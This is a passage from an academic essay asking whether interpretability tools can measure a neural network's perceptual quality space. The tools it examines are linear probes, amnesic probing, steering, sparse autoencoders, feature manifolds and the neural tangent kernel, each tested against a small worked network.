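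| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorizing words. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

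Critics doubt that the random-label task isolates the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table, with nothing to train, would correctly label nearly every word it had seen before. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

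In the worked network, selectivity is zero for every property because the three activations don't lie on one line, so a linear probe can learn any labeling of them. Yet the layer holds different numbers for A and B. With thousands of stimuli, half with a second-unit value near 1 and half near 9, a linear probe would separate the halves perfectly and fail on random labels. Selectivity would be high, but the network still wouldn't use the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable, but high selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

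### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property by removing it and observing what the network does without it. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on from the activations, and train another probe on what is left. They repeat this until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label, then feed the reduced activations to the rest of the network. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

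They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units. Before any removal, BERT identified the word at each position about 94 percent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
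| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of grammatical link | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Elazar and colleagues removed information about six properties from BERT, one at a time. A probe could detect quite reliably whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal.

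The result for grammatical links is much less informative, because removal left only 30 of each activation's 768 directions. Removal can also erase other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the removed labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but not for grammatical links. The phrase result applies only to the last step of the computation, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

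In the worked example, setting the first unit to zero for every stimulus makes the probability of "yes" 0.5 for all three, so A and C become indistinguishable. Setting it to its average of 1.67 makes the probability 0.84 for all three, so A and C are again indistinguishable. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the average, which is safer because the network may depend on a constant value, as with massive activations.

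### Moving along the probe's direction

A researcher can also add a multiple of the probe's direction to an activation and check whether the answers change. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction learned from 200 questions tracked whether a model's answers were correct. Moving Qwen2-7B's activations along this direction, from one extreme to the other, changed the model's results on 617 other questions by 9.1 percentage points. Moving them along a random direction or one at right angles to the learned direction changed the results by less than one point. Color directions work less reliably. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to color alone succeeded in 37 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt.

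This is better evidence of use than decoding, but a shift in the answers doesn't mean the network uses the direction the probe found. In the worked network, the linear probe that separates B from C with the smallest weights points along (2, −8), so 94 percent of its squared length lies on the unused unit. Moving B's activation along this direction to C still raises the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.95. The whole effect comes from the small part of the direction that lies on the first unit.

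Because the size of the step also matters, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether a steering direction still works when the step is only as large as the differences that real inputs produce. The path matters as well. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), moving activations in a straight line tended to produce predictions unlike the intended ones, while following the curved surface on which the activations lie kept predictions much closer to those intended.

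### A probe as a possible read-out

The best argument for probes is that a probe could become part of the network. Engineers often adapt a trained network by replacing its last layer, and a linear probe on the layer before is such a replacement. In the worked network, changing the second unit's outgoing weight from 0 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "yes" to 0.82 for A and 0.996 for B, so one small change would let the network tell them apart. A quality space covers the discriminations an individual *can* make, and a defender of probes could say that this network can very nearly make this one.

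But "can" may mean either having a capacity or being able to acquire it. Someone who has never studied French can learn to speak it, but she can't speak it now. A novice may be unable to tell two wines apart even though her nose responds differently to them. As with other perceptual learning, her quality space becomes finer only when she learns to tell them apart. Similarly, the network in the worked example has a hidden layer from which it could easily learn to discriminate A from B, but it can't discriminate them now.

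The defender can reply that the line between learning and performing is blurred, since people improve during an experiment and psychophysicists routinely let them practice before measuring a threshold. For a network, the line is fairly clear and depends on whether the weights have to change. A language model that begins to discriminate two things after reading a few examples in its prompt already had the capacity, because its weights stayed the same, whereas a model that can do so only after retraining lacked it.

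It is also hard to say how slight the retraining must be. With enough retraining, a network could learn to separate any two inputs that have different activations, and almost any two prompts do. Every difference would then count again, as it did for an observer who could read the exact probabilities. If we allow only small changes to the weights, the result depends on the arbitrary scale of the units. This dependence also weakens the defense of Euclidean distance as a guide to what a linear read-out could use.

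*Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes how language models read out what they represent. If the read-out changes but the representations stay the same, a probe will find the same space before and after post-training, even though the model now makes different discriminations.

A probe reveals a present capacity once someone makes it part of a working system. If a company attaches a probe to a chatbot's activations and blocks any request the probe flags as dangerous, the combined system discriminates dangerous requests from harmless ones, whether or not the chatbot would have done so alone.

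Probes can also show that a network lacks a capacity. If the whole computation passes through one layer and no probe of any kind can separate two inputs there, the network can't tell them apart either. The failure of a linear probe doesn't show this, because later layers may combine the units in ways that a weighted sum can't.

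## Sparse features as the dimensions of a quality space

A probe can find only properties that a researcher thought to look for. A method that learned the dimensions from the activations, without labels, would be closer to JND tests on colors, where researchers add dimensions as the results require them.

The units of a layer are the obvious dimensions to try, but a single unit often responds to unrelated things. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to pictures of both cars and cats. For each of the 256 units in one layer of the image classifier ResNet50, they compared the five pictures that excited the unit most. These pictures were less alike, on average, than the pictures that most excited certain weighted combinations of many units, called directions.

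According to the superposition hypothesis, units respond to several concepts because networks represent more concepts than they have units. For example, two units can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them. Later layers can still detect which concept is present if few occur at once. If all three occur together, their activations sum to (0, 0).

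Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give some evidence that activations add in this way. In a vision transformer, the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activation for a picture of both. They argue that if concepts combine like this, and each input contains only a few of them, sparse coding can recover them. Sparse coding describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

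### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It learns a list of features, called its dictionary, which is usually much longer than the list of units. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *f* with one number per feature:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

Each feature is therefore a ReLU unit with its own weights and constant. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

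*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of *V*, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how active the features are. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared Euclidean distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, *S*(*f*), penalizes active features, often by adding up their activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the *K* most active features for each input. If each of the three concepts in two units had its own feature, the activation (−0.5, 0.87) would become the list (0, 1, 0).

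The learned features could then be the dimensions of the quality space, with a stimulus's feature activations as its coordinates. A crimson patch might be high on a feature for red and low on one for paleness, a little like a color's position in hue, saturation and brightness. The distance between two stimuli would be the Euclidean or cosine distance between their coordinates. This candidate also seems to meet the sparseness requirement of HOT-4, the indicator of consciousness that requires sparse and smooth coding.

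### Distances that depend on the size of the dictionary

Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for red. Crimson and scarlet patches both activate only that feature, with a strength of 1, so their lists are the same and their cosine similarity is 1. A larger dictionary may split this feature into one for crimson and one for scarlet. The lists then become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine similarity of two nearly identical colors falls to 0, even though the network and its activations haven't changed.

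Features can also merge in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and each shape, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. With six features, a blue square has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a blue circle and 0 to a red triangle. With nine, both similarities are 0, so sharing a color no longer makes the blue square and the blue circle more similar.

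The sparsity penalty favors combined features such as "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each feature has an activation of 1, the activations add up to 2. A single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activation of 1.41.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, to test whether any size gives a canonical set, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be broken down further. They compared SAEs by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding such features usually reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

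Researchers have tested whether features break down further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features and explained 55 percent of the variance. One feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73 percent of the time. Because 45 percent of the variance remained unexplained, many features are probably only partly combinations of simpler ones.

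Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose whichever size suits their task. That is sensible for explaining or editing a model, but a quality space is supposed to belong to the perceiver, so its distances shouldn't depend on the researcher's goals.

One could defend this candidate by measuring distances between the rebuilt activations instead of the feature lists. The decoder directions for crimson and scarlet can be nearly parallel, and then the rebuilt activations stay close together after the split. But the rebuilt activations approximate the original ones, so this amounts to measuring Euclidean distance between the original activations with some added error, and the features no longer serve as the dimensions of the space.

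### Different features from different random starts

Two SAEs with the same dictionary size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had the same best match in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 percent of about 32,000 features in Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 percent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

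Even with nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less.

The type of SAE also affects how much the learned features overlap between random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU type than with TopK, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed.

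Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 percent, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words.

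The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace of the activations in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same region. This makes the instability less of a problem for the candidate, because a space doesn't need unique axes. For example, we can describe colors by hue, saturation and brightness or by two opposed color axes and brightness without changing the distances between them. But distances between lists of sparse features do change with the choice of features, so the finding is stronger evidence for a stable subspace than for stable features.

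### Circles and other curves

A single feature direction can't represent some properties. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and a straight line would put red at both ends. A hue space therefore needs a closed curve, which requires at least two dimensions.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts a multidimensional structure as one feature if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Position on a circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 0.5 forces the vertical one to be 0.87 or −0.87, so the two coordinates are not independent.

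Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features by grouping SAE features with similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. The researchers also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. However, a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

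Several models seem to arrange hues in a circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for an OpenAI text-embedding model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the colors in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B lay on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle and lightness as a further dimension. When they moved activations step by step between the typical activations of neighboring concepts, the model's answers on related tasks, such as naming the color for a color code, changed smoothly. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a closed ring of hues in vision-language models, with the shades called "green" bunched together.

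An SAE cannot represent such a ring with one feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs instead "tile" curved structures, with each feature covering one stretch and overlapping with others. This affects which hues count as similar. If each feature covers 30 degrees of the hue circle without overlap, and the pieces start at 0 degrees, then hues at 10 and 20 degrees share a feature, while hues at 20 and 40 do not. If the pieces start at 15 degrees, hues at 20 and 40 share a feature, while hues at 10 and 20 do not. Both SAEs describe the ring equally well, but the hue at 20 degrees is closer to 10 in the first and closer to 40 in the second. Bhalla and colleagues propose that this freedom in placing the pieces explains part of the difference between SAEs trained from different random starts.

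When features overlap in the hues they respond to, similarity changes more gradually, but hues too far apart to share a feature still have a similarity of 0, whether they are 60 or 180 degrees apart. Adding up the small distances between neighboring hues around the ring would restore the order, as it does for output distributions.

The best-studied curve concerns something like perception. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives word pieces, not letters, so it has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line. Its activations for counts of 1 to 150, averaged over many texts, lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 percent of their variance. Ten features each covered part of the curve, usually with two active at a time, and the features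 for larger counts covered wider ranges. That resembles human number perception, in which JNDs grow with quantity, although Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure the model's JNDs.

Deleting the subspace that contained the curve made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly worse at predicting anything else. Replacing the count in the activations with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. A linear probe also explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, so a researcher who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

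### Whether the points between are real

Researchers who fit a smooth curve through a few activations assume that the points on the curve between them are meaningful. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this assumption by reporting that distances along such curves correspond to distances between the resulting output distributions, as the match test requires.

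Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the activation of Llama 3.1 8B at a constant speed around the circle fitted to the days of the week, and found that the effect on the model's predictions depended on the layer. At layer 28, close to the output, the predictions changed smoothly. At layer 2, they changed little near each day and quickly in between. The sensitivity of the later layers had seven low points, one at each day. Under the pullback metric, the ring is squeezed at the days and stretched between them, much as a classifier's space is stretched at the borders of its categories.

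They also looked for inputs whose activations would fall in the gaps between days. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but phrases about the time of day moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

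Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They caution that researchers don't fully understand why activations sit in regions of low sensitivity, so the seven low points aren't decisive by themselves. There are also only seven day names, with nothing in between, whereas a picture can show any hue. Gupta and colleagues leave color to future work. For a vision model, an experimenter could show patches of every hue, check whether their activations fill the ring, and measure a JND at each point along it.

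### Whether networks code sparsely

If superposition is right, many layers don't meet HOT-4's sparse coding condition, because each concept is spread over many units. Some layers may meet it, such as the middle layer of Inception-v3 that Guest and Love found to be sparse.

If we apply the condition to SAE features instead, every layer seems to meet it, but only because the method guarantees it. An SAE that keeps 64 of 16,384 features for each input will always have 0.4 percent of them active, whatever the network is like. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found plausible-looking features even in transformers with random weights. It would be better evidence if a few features reconstructed a trained network's activations much more accurately than a random network's. Even then, the network doesn't compute the feature activations, because the researcher adds the encoder.

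The ten features for character counts are perhaps the closest match to what the indicator describes. Only a couple are active for each count, and they rise and fall gradually as the count grows, so the code is both sparse and smooth. But sparsity and smoothness can conflict. Representing a blue square with a single feature, instead of one for blue and one for square, makes the code sparser but removes the square's similarity to a blue circle.

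### Features and raw activations on the three tests

On the rewriting test, features have the same weakness as raw Euclidean distances, because SAE training reduces a Euclidean error. Suppose we train an SAE with one feature and a negligible sparsity penalty on the worked network's three activations. The feature fits best along the direction of greatest spread, which is mostly the unused second unit. If we divide that unit's values by ten, the best direction is mostly the first unit.

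| | Original layer | Second unit divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| A to B along the feature | 7.93 | 0.18 |
| A to C along the feature | 0.26 | 1.95 |
| Variance that the feature keeps | 96% | 90% |
| Probability of "yes" from the rebuilt activations of A, B and C | 0.88, 0.72, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.95 |

Both versions of the network give the same answers, but the feature separates B from the others in one version and C from the others in the second. The SAE that keeps the larger share of the variance loses the distinction the network makes, so the read-out could hardly tell A from C if it received that SAE's reconstructed activations. A larger dictionary would avoid this loss by also giving the unused unit a feature, but the features would then separate A from B, as the raw activations do. Paulo and Belrose note that standard training fixes every decoder direction at length 1. This removes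 the arbitrary scale of the features, but not that of the units they describe.

Unlike raw activations, features also depend on the dictionary's random initialization and size, so the distances can change even when the network stays the same.

Features can also fail the match test when stimuli differ only slightly, because an encoder sets weak responses to zero. Two such stimuli can get the same list even though the network responds to them differently. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions, the damage to its predictions was 2 percent of the damage from setting the activations to zero with the largest dictionary, and 8.5 percent with the smallest. These losses look small, but setting a whole layer to zero is so damaging that even 2 percent could include many fine distinctions, about which quality-space theory is strictest.

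Features do better on the use test. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the rebuilt activations and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word piece. Removing stable features worsened its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Setting a unit to zero can mislead because the network may rely on the unit's usual value, but zero is the usual value here, since even the stable features were active on only about 0.4 percent of word pieces. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the network uses the differences these features describe.

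Changing behavior in a controlled way by adjusting one feature is harder. Bhalla and colleagues describe such attempts as often ineffective or brittle, and suggest that pushing along one feature's direction moves an activation off the curve instead of along it. If they are right, a test for hue would have to target the whole ring. They also found that similar decoder directions were a poor guide to which features belonged together. Looking at which features tended to be active together, and which tended not to be, worked better.

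## Similarity as generalization in learning

The candidates so far compare two inputs by what a trained network does with them. We can also compare inputs by how far learning about one carries over to the other. Suppose someone teaches an animal or a network a new response to one stimulus. If the response carries over more to a second stimulus than to a third, the second is in some sense more similar to the first than the third is. Psychologists have long compared stimuli this way, and the method has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of training.

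### Generalization gradients

In a typical experiment, people learn to associate a circle with an electric shock. The experimenter then shows them circles of other sizes and measures how strongly they respond to each. According to *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, responses tend to weaken as the new stimuli look less like the original. Psychologists call this decline a generalization gradient.

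The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for these gradients. As Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, put it, the probability that a learned response extends to another stimulus falls roughly exponentially with psychological distance *d*:

*g*(*d*) = e^(−μ*d*)

Here μ sets how steeply the response falls. If the response drops to a half at a distance of 1, it drops to a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3. Shepard obtained psychological distance by arranging the stimuli in a space so that the probability of generalizing depends only on how far apart two stimuli are. This distance is not a physical quantity such as the difference in diameter between two circles.

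In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan (1990) explain where the exponential comes from. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. The berry belongs to a natural kind whose members occupy a region of the animal's psychological space. The animal doesn't know how large the region is or where it begins. In one dimension, the region is an interval. If an interval of length *s* contains the first berry, it also contains a berry at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. The animal has to average this probability over all possible lengths, giving more weight to long intervals because they are more likely to have included the first berry. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, which assumes as little as possible about them, the average is exactly e^(−*d*/*m*). Other reasonable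 assumptions give nearly the same curve.

On this theory, generalizing is not a failure to discriminate. The animal may see that the second berry is a little darker than the first and still avoid it, because the two probably belong to the same kind. Shepard and Kannappan apply the theory to objects "however distinct" from one another.

But some generalization does come from failures to discriminate. *Probing the role of perception in fear generalization* reports that when people failed to notice that a stimulus differed from the one they had learned to fear, they tended to respond more strongly to it. Shepard separated the two processes in a 1986 comment, *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification*. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky had found gradients that were not exponential, and Shepard suggested that Nosofsky's experiments, which used long training with very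 similar stimuli, had measured the noise that limits discrimination more than the judgment that two things belong together.

This matters for quality-space theory because JNDs measure which stimuli that noise makes hard to tell apart. A generalization gradient therefore gives one-sided evidence about a quality space. People who respond less to a new circle than to the original must be discriminating between the two, but people who respond equally to both may be unable to tell them apart, or may see the difference and still expect a shock from each.

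Similarity judgments don't settle which structure counts as the quality space. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) found support for Shepard's law with natural images, but the correlation between people's similarity judgments and how readily they generalized between the same images varied considerably across domains.

The exponential shape may also reveal less about minds than Shepard hoped. Frank (2018) argues in *The Price equation program* that it follows from requiring that a perceptual scale not depend on where we place its zero. An exponential meets this requirement because each additional unit of distance reduces the response by the same proportion. Artificial networks also don't always produce this shape. In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022), the gradients of an image-recognition network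 fell in a roughly straight line.

### A small network that generalizes

Shepard and Kannappan built a network that makes the link between gradients and hidden layers easy to see. It has 20 input units, one for each of 20 stimuli along a scale, such as tones of rising pitch. Each hidden unit responds to a range of neighboring stimuli, and units with wider ranges respond more weakly.

At first, training changes only the read-out weights. When the network learns a response to tone 10, the weight from every hidden unit active for tone 10 increases. Tone 11 activates many of the same units, so the response to it also rises, but the response to tone 20 rises less because tone 20 activates few of them. The resulting gradient is exponential. If the network later learns that tone 9 should not produce the response, the gradient drops sharply between 9 and 10. So the earlier broad gradient did not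 show that the network was unable to separate the two tones.

In a second simulation, Shepard and Kannappan also let the weights into the hidden units change. The network learned ten different responses in turn, each to tones 10 to 14, and then a new response to tone 10 alone. This time the gradient fell more steeply at the edges of the 10-to-14 group. Repeated training on the same group had stretched the space at its edges, but much more slowly than the network learned the responses themselves.

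### The effect of one training step

The neural tangent kernel extends the idea of overlap to any network. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for an input *x*, such as the score for "yes" in the worked network. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) is the list of rates at which this score changes with each weight. The kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

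It gives the effect on *x*′ of one small training step on *x*, for the following reasons.

1. To raise the score for *x*, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that score. The list of changes is therefore η∇*f*(*x*), where η is a small number that depends on the learning rate and the size of the error.
2. Any small list of weight changes alters the score for *x*′ by about the sum of each change times the rate for that weight, which is the inner product of the list with ∇*f*(*x*′).
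3. Combining the two, the score for *x*′ changes by about η*K*(*x*, *x*′).

If the kernel between *x* and *x*′ is large and positive, what the network learns from *x* carries over strongly to *x*′, and if it is zero, nothing carries over.

Suppose that only the two read-out weights in the worked network can change. The score is the sum of each hidden unit's value times its weight, so its gradient with respect to the weights is the pair of hidden-unit values, which is (1, 1) for A, (1, 9) for B and (3, 1) for C. The kernel is 1 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 10 for A and B, and 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 for A and C. The second unit contributes to the kernel even though its weight is zero, because training can change that weight.

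If we divide the second unit's values by ten, the network's answers stay the same, but the kernel becomes 1.09 for A and B and 3.01 for A and C. The table shows what happens when each version of the network takes one step that raises A's score by 0.1.

| | Original network | Second unit divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for A with itself | 2 | 1.01 |
| Kernel for A and B | 10 | 1.09 |
| Kernel for A and C | 4 | 3.01 |
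| Change in B's score | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Change in C's score | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| New probabilities of "yes" for A, B and C | 0.75, 0.82, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.96 |

Before the training step, no test of their answers could distinguish these two networks. The same step on A then carries over mostly to B in one network and mostly to C in the other. Afterward, an observer would need about 34 answers to each stimulus to tell A from B 75 percent of the time in the first network, and about 77,000 in the second. Two networks with identical discriminations can therefore generalize differently, so the kernel fails the rewriting test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that the kernel depends on the current weights and on how the network is parameterized.

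### Similarity from the network's perspective

In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021, first released in 2019), Charpiat, Girard and colleagues propose the kernel as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a network. They had trained networks to align satellite images with building maps, using training maps that were badly misaligned. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error still fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. The networks were probably averaging out the errors in similar examples, and to estimate this effect the researchers needed to know which examples were similar for the network.

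They reject comparing the outputs because a network might give the same output to two inputs for different reasons. Quality-space theory instead gives such inputs the same place, whatever the reasons.

Charpiat and colleagues suggest several versions of the measure. One divides the kernel by its value for the first input alone, which gives the change in the second score per unit change in the first. This version isn't symmetric, though a distance between two qualities should be. In the worked network, the influence of A on B is 5 and the influence of B on A is 0.12. Charpiat and colleagues also define a symmetric version, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When only the read-out can change, this is the cosine similarity of the hidden activations, which fails the rewriting test.

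They prove that, for most networks, two inputs with the same gradient also get the same output. This is because the gradient for the last layer's weights contains that layer's activations, and the same activations lead to the same output. The kernel therefore separates any two inputs that the network's scores separate, but it also separates some that the scores merge, such as A and B. It fails the match test for the same reason as the hidden layer.

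Charpiat and colleagues mention that natural gradients would make the measure independent of how the weights are scaled. A natural gradient step uses Fisher information to measure a weight change by its effect on the output distributions, instead of by how much the weights themselves change. If we calculate that effect over A, B and C in the worked network, a step that raises A's score by 0.1 raises B's by 0.02 and C's by 0.32, whether or not we have rescaled the second unit. This removes the problem in the table. But if we delete the unused unit, a step that raises A's score by 0.1 also raises B's by 0.1, because A and B then have the same activation. Deleting the unit changes no answers, so the measure still fails the rewriting test. The result also depends on which stimuli we include in the calculation.

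Their experiments suggest that the kernel nevertheless reflects something about how networks discriminate inputs. They trained networks to reproduce a sine wave, and as the wave became faster, each input had fewer close neighbors under the kernel, as we would expect if a harder task forces a network to separate its inputs more finely. For satellite images, the nearest neighbors of a suburban patch were mostly patches with the same kinds of buildings and vegetation, while neighbors chosen by activation distances in a different network often made little sense. This second comparison relies on the researchers' impression of which patches look alike, so it is better evidence of the kernel's usefulness than of what the network could discriminate.

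### How the kernel changes during training

In theory, the kernel of an extremely wide network barely changes during training, so a single similarity structure would govern everything the network learns. In ordinary networks, the kernel does change. In the satellite experiment, patches tended to have fewer close neighbors in later rounds, apart from a general shift in the second round that may have come from incomplete training. Charpiat and colleagues interpret the decline as a growing ability to distinguish patches.

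Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, followed the change in a network small enough to understand completely. The network learned to add two numbers modulo 29, as on a clock with 29 hours, and researchers know that it does this by representing the numbers as waves. Lin calculated the kernel for pairs of inputs and extracted its main directions. One group of directions matched the waves for the sum, scoring 26.5 out of 28, against 1.8 for random directions. This match was weak before training and rose fastest at about the time the network began to solve problems it had not seen. Another group matched the waves for the individual numbers even before training, so part of the kernel's structure came from the network's design.

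In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the kernel's main directions matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of main directions in the activations did. This match shows that the kernel agrees with our categories. The addition results are better evidence that the kernel reflects what a network uses, because there Lin could compare it with a known method of calculation.

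Pedro Domingos proved a theorem that uses the changing kernel to express the output of the finished network. When a network is trained in very small steps, its final output for an input equals its initial output plus a contribution from every training example. Each contribution is the sum, over all training steps, of the kernel between the input and that example multiplied by the error on that example at that step. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends this result to the training methods engineers use in practice. In its experiments, the kernel gradually came to reflect the classes the network was learning.

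According to the theorem, a network's present answers depend on the kernels it had throughout its training, while its present kernel determines the effect of the next step. Guo and colleagues show that the training method also matters. Adam, a common method, gives some directions of the gradient more weight than others, based on the sizes of recent gradients. Two identical copies of a network, trained on the same data by different methods, could therefore generalize what they learn to different stimuli. The weights don't determine which method someone will use next.

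The kernel may sometimes predict the effects of training well beyond a single step. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values, further training of a language model behaves approximately as if the kernel were fixed. The starting kernel is then a fairly good guide to what the model will learn from all of that training.

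### Whether a readiness to learn belongs to the present space

In quality-space theory, learning can make a quality space finer or coarser. Young and colleagues describe people who could not tell apart the smells of certain mirror-image molecules until classical conditioning taught them to. But when two odors often occur together, people can find them harder to tell apart, and Young and colleagues take this to mean that the number of distinct qualities has fallen.

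A supporter of learning-based similarity could also point out that we already train animals to test whether they can discriminate between stimuli. If an animal responds the same way to two colors on the first trial, we don't conclude that it sees them as the same. By this standard, we should test the example network by rewarding it for answering "yes" to B but not to A. It would soon learn to separate them, and the kernel would help predict how quickly.

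Young and colleagues support this view with another argument. When people learn names for two wines that had seemed identical, they often quickly begin to taste the difference. The researchers suggest the best explanation is that the wines had always produced two different mental qualities, and the names made people aware of them. If fast learning is evidence of qualities that already exist, how readily a network learns might be evidence too.

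But this argument requires the novices to have discriminated between the wines all along without being aware of it. We could check that by asking them to guess, and Young and colleagues call for such tests. The network in the worked example would fail the corresponding check, because it gives the same output probabilities for A and B. For the mirror-image molecules, Young and colleagues themselves say that the finer qualities arose after conditioning.

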